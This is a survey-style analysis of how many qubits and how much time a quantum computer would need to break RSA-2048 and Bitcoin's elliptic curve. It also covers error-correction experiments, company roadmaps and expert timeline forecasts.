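Babbush and colleagues call neutral-atom and trapped-ion computers "slow-clock" machines, because their basic operations take 100 to 1,000 times longer than those of superconducting, photonic or silicon "fast-clock" machines. Their half-million-qubit estimate for Bitcoin's elliptic curve assumes a fast-clock machine with the same qubit grid, error rate and cycle time as Gidney's. Their two circuits, with 70 million and 90 million Toffoli gates, take 18 and 23 minutes respectively at 15 microseconds per gate.

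About half of that work does not depend on the victim's public key, so an attacker could do it in advance. Once the key appeared, the rest would take 9 or 12 minutes, possibly fast enough to forge a payment before the network confirms the genuine one.

A slow-clock machine could match this speed only by being much larger. Finishing in nine minutes requires half a million magic states per second. Producing them would occupy 25,000 physical qubits with a one-microsecond cycle, but 2.5 million with a 100-microsecond cycle. The original Pinnacle estimates show the same trade-off. At an error rate of 0.1%, factoring an RSA-2048 number within a month would take 9.5 million qubits with a one-millisecond cycle, compared with fewer than 100,000 with a faster cycle.

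### Qubits that suppress one kind of error

The smallest machine proposed for factoring an RSA-2048 number within days uses "cat qubits", a different kind of superconducting qubit that the French company Alice & Bob is developing. Ordinary qubits suffer from bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of the amplitude for 1. Cat qubits make bit flips extremely rare by design, so the error-correcting code has to correct mainly phase flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 3.14 days. It also estimates that about 30,000 could break Bitcoin's elliptic curve in one hour, a rough upper bound because the calculation reuses parts designed for RSA.

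The estimate assumes no bit flips during the computation, which in practice means that each qubit goes about a century between them. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months, enough for a much smaller test problem, is far longer than anyone has measured. Their fallback is an extra layer of error correction, which would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits if the qubits managed only an hour between bit flips. That is still a small fraction of Gidney's million. The phase-flip rate matters less, since doubling it adds only about 3,000 qubits and half a day.

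### Why the estimates do not form one falling curve

The estimated size of the required machine appears to have fallen from 20 million qubits to about 12,000 in seven years, but much else changed between the estimates, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Cycle | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 µs | grid, four connections |
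| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | 1 µs | grid, four connections |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | 1 month | 1 µs | long-range, changing connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | P-256 | 11,961 | 264 days | 1 ms | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | P-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 ms | movable atoms, parallel gates |
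| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 ms | movable atoms, parallel gates |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Bitcoin's curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 1 µs | grid, four connections |
| Webster and colleagues, September 2026 | RSA-2048 | 120,000 | 1 month | 1 µs | eight fixed connections |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1 µs | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
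| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 997,192 | 2.7 days | 1 µs | grid, four connections |

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 on a single grid with four connections per qubit has not fallen since May 2025. Estimates since then are lower mostly because they assume different hardware, and the 11,961-atom machine also attacks an easier target. We would therefore learn more about the size of a real attack machine from progress on that hardware than from another low estimate.

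Older estimates can overstate the size of the machine needed. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, still lists as conservative a 2022 estimate that breaking Bitcoin's curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. That estimate predates circuits that need far fewer gates.

### Circuits improved with AI

The circuits have improved quickly in 2026, partly through AI. For RSA, the largest savings come from the way Gidney's design does arithmetic. Instead of working with 2,048-bit numbers directly, it uses their remainders after division by some 20,000 small primes. For example, 99 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other whole number below 221 leaves the same pair. The remainders are short, so the machine can process them one prime at a time in a few qubits.

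For each prime, the machine repeatedly looks up a number in a precomputed table, using a small group of exponent qubits to select the entry. With seven qubits, each selection takes 120 Toffoli gates. Gidney's design repeats the selection for every prime, even though the exponent qubits are the same. If one lookup returns the entries for eight primes together, the machine makes the selection once for all eight, but it needs more qubits to hold the results.

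Two papers used this idea in November 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, had a language model search for ways to reorganise the whole computation. Their circuit shares lookups among 22 primes and needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 6.5 billion and 1,399 in Gidney's published design. Some of its registers can overflow, but the probability is around 10⁻¹⁰, so random testing would almost certainly miss the error. The team therefore proved limits on how often this happens and checked the gate sequences of representative circuits for all the primes.

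Sharma and Lau, who also worked with AI agents, examined how much such savings help on actual hardware. On Gidney's grid, one of their circuits needs 997,192 physical qubits and takes 2.7 days. Gidney's estimate was five days, but most of the difference comes from timing assumptions. Under Sharma and Lau's assumptions, Gidney's settings would take 3.1 days, so the new circuit is only about 14% faster. With 3.2 million qubits, the time falls to 16 hours. Their circuit with the fewest gates, 0.83 billion, takes 26 hours on a slightly larger machine because its wider lookups are slow. On one of the neutral-atom designs, their best circuit that fits takes 29 years, compared with 25 years for the older circuit.

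For elliptic curves, nearly all the computation is point addition. A recent design uses 16 exponent qubits at a time to select one of 65,536 precomputed points, so a full run needs only 28 additions. Google withheld its point-addition circuit, but *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) described an open one with similar resource requirements in June.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents competed to minimise the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Software checked each entry, and participants could build on one another's circuits. By late July they had reduced the score by 86%, to half of Google's. The contest's task was slightly easier than the real one, because one of the two points being added was an ordinary known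 number. Long and colleagues therefore built a version that can select the point in superposition. It needs 1,162 logical qubits and 1.68 million Toffoli gates per addition. Both figures are below Google's, although the two teams count differently. The circuit gives the right answer for 99.8% of random inputs.

Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, used a circuit from the contest to divide the attack into 102 shorter runs. Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates for the single-run design they use as a baseline. They also prove that splitting alone could shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86, for the usual kind of run and with no more than a tenfold increase in total work. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient arithmetic. The effect on the physical machine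 would be modest, because a small change in code distance changes the error rate a lot. By the surface-code rule, tolerating four times as many errors would lower the distance by less than one step, and even a full step, from 25 to 23, would save only 15% of the physical qubits.

### What could lower or raise the figures

Pappalardo and colleagues list three largely independent ways to reduce an estimate: better algorithms, hardware and error correction. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and later work is consistent with that. For neutral atoms, Cain and colleagues expect denser codes to reduce the number of qubits by at most another factor of two, but think the running time could fall by more than a factor of ten. Babbush and colleagues note that AI has recently sped up the search for better codes, which would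 most help designs with long-range connections.

The estimates could also be too low. Most of them assume that every operation fails with the same probability, usually 0.1%. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) identifies the error rate of two-qubit operations as the most important input, and finds that no published estimate accounts for how widely measured rates vary. Under the surface-code rule, if the physical error rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the distance has to rise from 25 to 37 to keep the logical error rate at 10⁻¹³. This more than doubles the physical qubits per logical qubit. At 0.5%, the distance is 87 and each logical qubit needs about 15,500 physical ones, eleven times as many as at 0.1%. At 0.05%, it would need about 40% fewer than at 0.1%.

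Qubit counts also leave out much of the engineering. Mundada and colleagues point out that control wiring grows almost in proportion to the number of qubits on most platforms, and that IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor chip needed about a mile of it inside a single refrigerator. A machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits would probably have to be built from many linked modules, and most of the estimates above do not account for the links.

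## How far is today's hardware from that size?

The machines with the best published error correction have about 100 physical qubits, while the most thoroughly studied design for breaking RSA-2048 needs almost a million. Today's qubits also make too many errors. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on processors from Google, IBM and the trapped-ion company Quantinuum. They found that one run of an attack on RSA-2048 would be roughly 100,000 times larger than the largest computation these machines can complete.

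An attack machine must run for hours while keeping logical errors extremely rare, interpreting error checks as they arrive and applying reliable logical gates. The best results on these requirements come from different laboratories, often using incompatible hardware. The table compares those results with what Gidney's 2025 design needs.

| Requirement | Gidney's design for RSA-2048 | Leading published results |
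|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | about 900,000 | 98 to 156 in leading processors; 6,100 in an atom array that has not computed |
| Logical error rate per cycle | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (trapped ions) |
| Time to decode and react | 10 microseconds | 63 microseconds for decoding alone, on a small code (superconducting) |
| Error rate of magic states | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻⁴ (superconducting) |
| Continuous error correction | 12 hours per run, or 4 × 10¹⁰ cycles | 10⁶ cycles, or about one second (superconducting) |

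### Storing a logical qubit

In 2024 Google showed that enlarging a surface-code grid on its 105-qubit Willow chip made the logical qubit more reliable. *Quantum Technologies* (2026), a review, reports that at distance 7 the logical qubit used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle, and that each step up in distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, divided the error rate by 2.14.

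This suppression factor largely determines how big a logical qubit has to be. At 2.14 per step, getting from Google's error rate to 10⁻¹⁵ would take another 37 steps. The distance would then be 81, and each logical qubit would need about 13,000 physical ones. For his design, Gidney assumes hardware with a factor of roughly ten.

Quantinuum has since measured a factor of 12. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used the company's Helios machine, which holds 98 barium ions and can move them so that any two interact. They tested the colour code, a relative of the surface code, at distances 3, 5 and 7, using 13, 37 and 73 ions. The error rate per round of checks fell from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, then to 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the trend continued, nine more steps in distance would reach 10⁻¹⁵ with fewer than 1,000 ions per logical qubit.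 But that is a long extrapolation, and the distance-7 figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 trials of 20 rounds each.

Much of the improvement came from correcting "leakage", in which an ion slips out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1 into one of six others nearby. A leaked ion spreads errors to every ion it interacts with. Lavasani and colleagues used lasers to return leaked ions to the original two levels during the machine's usual cooling step, so the repair took no extra time. It reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

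The drawback of trapped ions and other slow-clock hardware is their low speed. In the tests by Proctor and colleagues, Helios performed about 300 operations per second and Willow 20 million. A round of checks on Helios takes milliseconds, so each run of Gidney's attack would take years instead of 12 hours unless the machine did much more of the work in parallel.

Results on other machines are less advanced. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that increasing the distance from 3 to 6 reduced errors by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 on an IBM processor available over the cloud. But the experiment used rectangular patches, lengthened in only one direction, so each patch gained protection against only one type of error. For neutral atoms, *Quantum Technologies* cites an experiment in which errors fell by a factor of 2.14 between distances 3 and 5. This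 matches Google's figure only by coincidence, and the two numbers measure different things because the atom experiment lasted only four rounds and used information about which atoms had gone missing.

### Computing with logical qubits

In 2026, several groups moved from storing logical qubits to computing with them on superconducting chips. A common technique is lattice surgery, which joins two neighbouring patches by measuring checks across their boundary and then separates them. Wang, Shen and colleagues used it at Zhejiang University (*A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, 2026), and *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) reports using it to transfer a logical qubit's state. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports the most complete set of gates,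 with three standard logical gates (CNOT, Hadamard and phase) performed on a 107-qubit chip. The researchers repeated the error checks throughout and kept every run, including those in which the checks signalled an error.

On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues measured an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per two-qubit logical operation at distance 5, about a tenth of the rate at distance 3. Distance 7 would have needed more ions than the machine has.

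These are all "Clifford" gates, and a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains nothing else. Shor's algorithm also needs Toffoli gates, and therefore magic states. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a Willow chip of a way to make them with fewer resources. The team prepared a rough magic state in a small code, measured whether the logical qubit was in the intended state, and discarded the attempt if any check signalled an error. About 8% of attempts survived, with an error rate of around 10⁻⁴, some 40 times lower than without the procedure. *Science* published the work in October 2026, according to Rosenfeld and Gidney's *Bringing the magic* (2026).

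An attack on RSA-2048 needs magic states with an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, a million times lower. Discarding most attempts is acceptable, because factories can make magic states in advance. Preserving the states' quality afterwards is a bigger problem. When Rosenfeld and colleagues transferred a magic state into a distance-5 surface code, errors from the following cycles cancelled out the improvement. Better magic states will therefore help little until the logical qubits that hold them also improve.

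Logical qubits can make a machine less capable at first. Proctor and colleagues used a benchmark of random circuits that alternate single-qubit rotations with two-qubit gates. A machine's score is the size of the largest circuit it can run with enough of the signal surviving. Willow scored 216, IBM's ibm_boston 204 and Helios 1,504, but Helios scored only 40 when it ran the test on logical qubits with a simple distance-3 code. One operation can rotate a bare ion by any angle, but the same rotation on a logical qubit needs a series of magic states, each of which introduces errors.

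Physical qubits will still need error correction in the long run. The same team estimates that a machine without it can reach a score of at most about 1 divided by twice its error rate. An attack on RSA-2048 corresponds to a score of 250 million, which would require an error rate of about two in a billion.

Counts of logical qubits in news reports can also mislead, because they may include qubits encoded with a code that only detects errors. Ivezic explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) that the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. Such a code can reveal an error but not where it occurred, so the computation must be restarted. Restarting is practical for short circuits but not for those with hundreds of millions of gates. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and the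 bank JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The individual parts of the computation were fault-tolerant, but the team did not establish that the whole was.

### Decoding and long runs

The decoder that locates errors can lag behind during Clifford gates, because the control software can record a correction and apply it later. The machine has to wait for the decoder's result when it runs a Toffoli gate.

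Gidney allows ten microseconds for this. *Quantum Technologies* describes a superconducting experiment at distance 5 in which the decoder kept up with a new set of checks every 1.1 microseconds but took 63 microseconds on average to return a result. With that delay, the additions in Gidney's design would take at least two and a half times as long. A distance-25 patch also produces 26 times as much data per cycle as a distance-5 patch.

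Codes with long-range connections are harder to decode. IBM plans to use one that stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits. According to *Belief Propagation Convergence Prediction for Bivariate Bicycle Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026), decoding takes about 46 microseconds when a fast method works and about 108 when that method fails and a slower one takes over. Slow-clock machines have more time to decode. The neural-network decoders that Lavasani and colleagues tested need a few hundred microseconds, which is fast enough for Helios, though the team decoded all its data after the experiment.

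The longest run in the superconducting experiment was a million cycles, or about a second. Hardware drifts over several hours. In the magic-state experiment, drift changed the logical error rate by around 10⁻⁴ in about an hour, a change as large as the error rate itself. Google is trying to counter drift by using the error checks to retune the controls. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025), a learning algorithm trained on 25-cycle circuits also lowered errors in circuits of up to 150 cycles.

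Neutral-atom machines also lose atoms. In 2025, a Harvard-led team kept an array of more than 3,000 atoms running for over two hours by continually replacing lost ones, but did not run an error-corrected computation. The largest array, with 6,100 atoms, is in the Caltech laboratory of Manuel Endres, a co-founder of Oratomic. It has about half the 11,961 atoms in the smallest design for breaking P-256, but Physics World reports that nobody has yet computed with the array.

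### Company roadmaps

IBM plans to deliver Starling, which it calls the first fault-tolerant quantum computer, in 2029. It is meant to have about 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. That is too small to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, which takes about 1,200 logical qubits in published designs. Starling's planned successor, Blue Jay, would be roughly large enough, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations in 2033 under IBM's 2025 roadmap.

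IBM's record on intermediate steps is mixed. It delivered the 1,121-qubit Condor chip in 2023, as promised, but then turned to smaller chips with lower error rates. In August, IBM (2026) announced that it had joined two refrigeration modules and cooled them to within 15 thousandths of a degree of absolute zero. It intends to link hundreds of chips in such modules. Kookaburra, the processor meant to test the 12-logical-qubit code, was due in 2026, but IBM did not mention it in the August announcement or in another in October.

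IBM also now plans to link two larger Nighthawk processors in 2027 instead of nine smaller ones, according to an Ars Technica report that Holwerda quotes in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (2026). Each will have 520 qubits, as Ramesh reports in *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor* (2026), so the total is still just over 1,000. IBM (2026) kept that total as its 2027 goal in its November announcement. The change makes the target easier to reach, but it postpones a test of the many links between chips that a much larger machine would need.

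Other companies have set comparable or more ambitious goals. Quantinuum promised a 96-ion machine called Helios for 2025 and delivered one with 98 ions. Its next large goal is a fault-tolerant machine called Apollo in 2029. IonQ, another trapped-ion company, announced two-qubit gates with an error rate of 0.01% in October 2025, ten times better than most attack designs assume. Its plan for two million physical qubits by 2030 still depends on an enormous increase in scale. PsiQuantum, which uses photons, agreed in 2024 to build a machine with about a million qubits in Brisbane by the end of 2027. The main results it published in 2025 concern components, including an error rate of about 0.8% in the measurement that joins two photonic qubits.

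mdrquantum (2026), in *How far away is a quantum computer that can break modern encryption?*, a consultancy's assessment, argues that all the roadmaps depend at some point on major breakthroughs in areas such as power, connectivity or manufacturing. The plans of IonQ and PsiQuantum fit this description best. Quantinuum's and IBM's next steps are closer to what they have already built.

### DARPA's independent tests

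The US defence research agency DARPA launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to check such plans. It aims to determine whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. IBM (2026) describes three stages. Companies submit a concept in Stage A and a detailed research plan, including its risks, in Stage B. In Stage C, an independent team tests their hardware.

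Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in October 2026 (Edwards, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*, 2026). Atom Computing says this stage is worth up to $300 million (Stanciuc, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, 2026). The first two stages assessed plans, and the hardware tests are only now beginning, so IBM's research director went too far in saying that the selection "validates the strength" of the company's approach. Still, passing two rounds of outside review is better evidence than a roadmap alone. DARPA's results should be especially useful for assessing companies that publish little about their complete systems.

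### The objection from correlated noise

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued for about two decades that large quantum computers will not work. Error correction relies on errors being mostly independent. In a distance-25 code, about 13 physical errors have to combine to cause a logical error, which is extremely unlikely if they are independent. Kalai conjectures that errors in entangled qubits are correlated, and that many qubits fail together in large entangled states. A single such event could defeat the code, however reliable each qubit is. Kalai also argues that small noisy machines cannot reach the quality that error correction requires.

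In theory, error correction can tolerate correlated errors as long as the correlations weaken quickly enough as more qubits are involved. Experiments so far suggest that real noise behaves this way. If errors synchronised as codes grew, larger codes would not help, but on Helios each increase in code size reduced the error rate by a factor of about 12. Lavasani and colleagues also looked for correlations directly and found that, at distance 7, the result of each check was correlated only with others in the same round and the rounds next to it.

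But the distance-7 experiment covered only about 600,000 rounds, far too few to detect something that happens once in a billion rounds. In its 2024 work, Google also ran a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error, for much longer. It found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles. At that rate, a 12-hour run would have about a six in a million chance of avoiding them, and a machine with thousands of chips would probably have many more. Engineers had already made such bursts much rarer by redesigning the chips, and a larger code might survive some of them. Kalai's claim that error correction cannot work even on small machines now looks wrong, but nobody has shown that correlated errors are rare enough for a machine with a million qubits.

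### What factoring records measure

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records* (2025), Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mock the supposed factoring records of quantum computers. They match the records for 15 and 21 with a dog that barks three times, since 3 is a factor of both. Some other records used numbers whose two prime factors were almost equal. Both factors then lie close to the number's square root, so even a 1981 home computer can find them, however many digits they have. Other experiments used knowledge of the answer to simplify the circuit.

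Gutmann and Neuhaus are right that these records are not evidence of progress towards breaking RSA, but that doesn't mean there has been no progress. In a 2025 blog post, Gidney explains why the largest number factored is a poor measure of progress at this stage. Factoring 15 is unusually easy. Repeatedly squaring 2 and taking the remainder after division by 15 gives 2, 4, and then 1 every time. Multiplying by 1 requires no work, and multiplying by 2 or 4 only rotates the number's four bits. For 21, the remainders never reach 1, so every exponent qubit requires a real multiplication. Gidney counts 21 two-qubit gates in the circuit for factoring 15 and 2,405 in the circuit for factoring 21.

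If one gate in a thousand fails, the circuit that factors 15 has a 98% chance of running without an error, and the circuit that factors 21 has about a 9% chance. Hardware has to improve a great deal to get from 15 to 21. Progress should be much faster once error correction works well. With a suppression factor of 12, raising the code distance by six allows a computation about 1,700 times as long. The largest number honestly factored could stay tiny for years and then grow very quickly, so its small size today is little reassurance.

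Gidney's argument removes the one test that outsiders could easily check, so sceptics can fairly ask for another. A good candidate is the benchmark on which Helios did worse with logical qubits than with physical ones. When a machine scores higher on it with logical qubits, error correction will have started to extend what quantum computers can do.

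## When might such a machine exist?

Published forecasts range from about 2029 to after 2050. In the longest-running survey, experts gave an average chance of 28% to 49% that someone will build, within ten years, a machine able to break RSA-2048. Their answers imply that the chance reaches 50% between about 2035 and 2040. A machine that can break an elliptic-curve key could come sooner, because it can be smaller. But no forecasting method has a long enough record to rule out a much longer wait.

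### Asking the experts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has published the survey since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run it at evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. Each year they ask how likely somebody is to build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Respondents answer for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, choosing one of seven probability ranges each time.

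Mosca and Piani then calculate two averages, one from the bottom of each chosen range and one from the top. The 32 experts whose answers Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, list in full gave these estimates for the next ten years:

| Chosen range | Experts | Value for lower average | Value for upper average |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 4 | 0% | 1% |
| 1–5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
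| 5–30% | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| about 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |
| 70–95% | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| 95–99% | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| over 99% | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| All | 32 | average 19% | average 34% |

The gap between 19% and 34% comes from the width of the ranges assigned to the experts' answers, not from a margin of error. If all 32 experts had answered "about 50%", the result would have been 30% to 70%. The averages also don't show how deeply the experts were split. Nearly half put the chance below 5%, while the five highest estimates account for two thirds of the lower average.

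The latest edition came out in March 2026. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, report averages of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen, from 26 experts. Half of them chose "about 50%" or higher for the ten-year period, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*

The upper ten-year average was 31% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, so 49% is a big jump. Part of the jump is automatic, because the ten-year window ends a year later in each edition. In the 2024 answers, the upper average rises from 34% at ten years to 62% at fifteen, or nearly six points a year. If opinions had not changed, the figure a year later would therefore have been about 40%.

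Ivezic suspects that much of the rest is noise. He points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26, and that two or three people changing their answers can shift the result. With 26 respondents, one expert who moves from "5–30%" to "about 50%" raises the upper average by 1.5 points. A 15-point rise is too large for a few such changes to explain, but a change in who answered could have caused it.

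Mosca and Piani found that the 14 experts who answered every survey from 2019 to 2024 kept their estimates for a given calendar year roughly consistent from one survey to the next. Among all respondents, estimates for the mid-2030s were higher in the 2019–2021 surveys than in the next two. Mosca and Piani attribute the drop to a reassessment after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer.

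### How the survey is misquoted and what it leaves out

Secondary accounts often distort these numbers. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* presents the top of the range as a single estimate and applies it to Bitcoin, although the survey question concerns RSA. Ivezic gives the lower ten-year average for 2024 as 14%, which is the upper five-year average. Citigroup's *Quantum Threat* (2026) calls a code-breaking machine "likely" in the next decade, when the latest edition of the survey put the average at 19% to 34%.

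The survey question sets a high bar. A machine built to Gidney's design would not count, because it would take about five days to break an RSA-2048 key. A machine that broke elliptic-curve keys in twenty minutes would not count either. Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that RSA-2048 has become a misguided benchmark for this reason. The survey also closed before the 2026 designs for machines with 100,000 qubits or fewer appeared. This suggests that the first dangerous machine could come earlier than the survey averages imply.

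A machine built in secret could come even earlier. Ivezic reports that most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. None of the respondents works in China, and few work at companies building these machines or at national laboratories with classified programmes.

### Extrapolating from past hardware

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to replace opinion with data. They collected the specifications of quantum computers built between 2003 and 2020 and gave each machine a score, the number of "generalized logical qubits" it could support. The score divides the number of physical qubits by the number that the surface code would need for one extremely reliable logical qubit. With a physical error rate p, that number is

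(4 × log(√10 × p/10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01/p) + 1)²

where 10⁻¹⁸ is the logical error rate they wanted and 0.01 is the threshold. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so a machine with 1,000 such qubits scores 0.25. At 0.01%, it gives 900.

Sevilla and Riedel then fitted exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines, and combined the two trends into a single score. They measured the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of their 39 data points. They projected with 90% confidence that the score would reach 1, their milestone for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, between 2026 and 2033. They projected that it would reach 4,100, which they took as the requirement for breaking RSA-2048, between 2039 and 2058, with a median of early 2050.

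They considered the model's pace of progress optimistic. The machine with the most qubits is rarely the one with the fewest errors, but the model combines both records as if one machine held them. It also assumes that exponential improvement continues for decades. However, a version using only data from 2014 onwards gave much earlier dates, which shows how sensitive the result is to a few data points.

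Six years later, no machine has reached a score of 1, which is consistent with the forecast. Even 156 qubits, the most in today's leading processors, would score 0.04 at an error rate of 0.1%. The forecast failed on the timing of a proof of concept. The model put the chance of one before 2026 below 5%, but Google showed in 2024 that error correction improves as the code grows, which most people would call a proof of concept. The discrepancy comes from the model's definition, which requires a logical qubit far more reliable than a demonstration needs.

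The bigger problem is that the forecast's target is too high. At an error rate of 0.1%, 4,100 of these logical qubits would take 16 million physical ones, about 18 times as many as Gidney's 2025 design needs. That is a little over four doublings, so if qubit numbers double every one to two years, correcting the target alone moves the median date from 2050 to between 2042 and 2046, and the date by which the chance reaches 5% from 2039 to between 2031 and 2035. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) calls ignoring advances in algorithms a common mistake in such forecasts.

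### A simpler calculation

The same kind of reasoning fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose someone has 1,000 good qubits, with errors low enough for error correction to work well. Getting to a million takes ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Qubits needed | Doublings | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
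| 1 million | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 12,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 7.2 years |

The choice of machine matters as much as the doubling time. The last row is for the smallest neutral-atom design, which is also very slow.

Nobody yet has the 1,000 good qubits. The machines with the best error correction have about 100, and increasing that tenfold adds another 3.3 doublings, or three to seven years. It is also unclear which doubling time to use. IBM's largest chip went from 127 qubits in 2021 to 1,121 in 2023, doubling about every eight months. Google's main processor went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, doubling once in five years. Google's progress was probably more important, though, because the qubits in its 2024 processor, Willow, were good enough for error correction to remove more errors than it introduced.

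The calculation should therefore include error rates. Under the surface-code rule, lowering the physical error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% halves the number of qubits needed, which is equivalent to doubling the number available. Some gains come suddenly and require no extra hardware, like the leakage repair on Quantinuum's Helios. Once a company has a working module and a reliable way to link modules, it could build many copies at once, so the number of qubits might jump instead of doubling steadily. One expert in the 2024 survey put the odds of breaking RSA within ten years near zero but expected that progress "won't be linear" and could accelerate very suddenly.

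Reductions in the estimated number of qubits needed have mattered about as much as growth in hardware. Between 2019 and 2025, the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 on a simple grid of qubits halved every 16 months on average. If that continued while hardware doubled every 18 months, closing the gap of ten doublings would take seven years instead of 15. However, there is little reason to expect the estimate for the grid to keep falling at that rate, because it has stalled since 2025.

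Funding could speed up or slow down progress. Doubling the number of qubits ten times would multiply the cost of a machine by about a thousand unless each qubit gets cheaper, so funders would have to keep paying more before there is much to sell. According to Mosca and Piani, investment in quantum start-ups slowed in 2023, although public funding held up.

Scaling could also stop at some size if wiring, links between chips or correlated errors prove too hard to manage. Calculations based on doubling don't account for this. One respondent to the 2024 survey never put the chance of success above 50%, even within 30 years, and expected that within 20 to 25 years researchers would either have succeeded or have found out what stood in the way. But 28 of the 32 respondents put the chance within 30 years above 70%.

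### Individual forecasts

Scott Aaronson's view has attracted the most attention and has often been misreported. In November 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. Investors shared the remark as evidence that a sceptic had conceded. In *Quantum Investment Bros* (2025), Aaronson explains that factoring 15 would be enough to fulfil it, and that he meant only that he couldn't confidently rule it out. He thinks there are no good grounds for being nearly certain that a quantum computer will break 2,048-bit keys within three to five years.

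Aaronson also denies having changed his mind about the science. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, published that December, he explains that the hardware results of 2025 met or exceeded his expectations and led him to take companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. Someone who thought in 2015 that the machine was more than a decade away can think in 2025 that it might be close without contradicting that earlier view.

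Aaronson gave a stronger warning in April 2026. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, he writes that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now tell him that a machine able to break deployed cryptography should be possible by around 2029. He adds that they may be overoptimistic and that he is "not a timing guy". This evidence is second-hand, and he does not name his sources. They may know of unpublished progress, but people who work on a technology also tend to underestimate how long it will take.

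In 2023, Bernstein estimated a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would do so by 2032. Both estimates predate the designs that reduced the requirement to below a million qubits.

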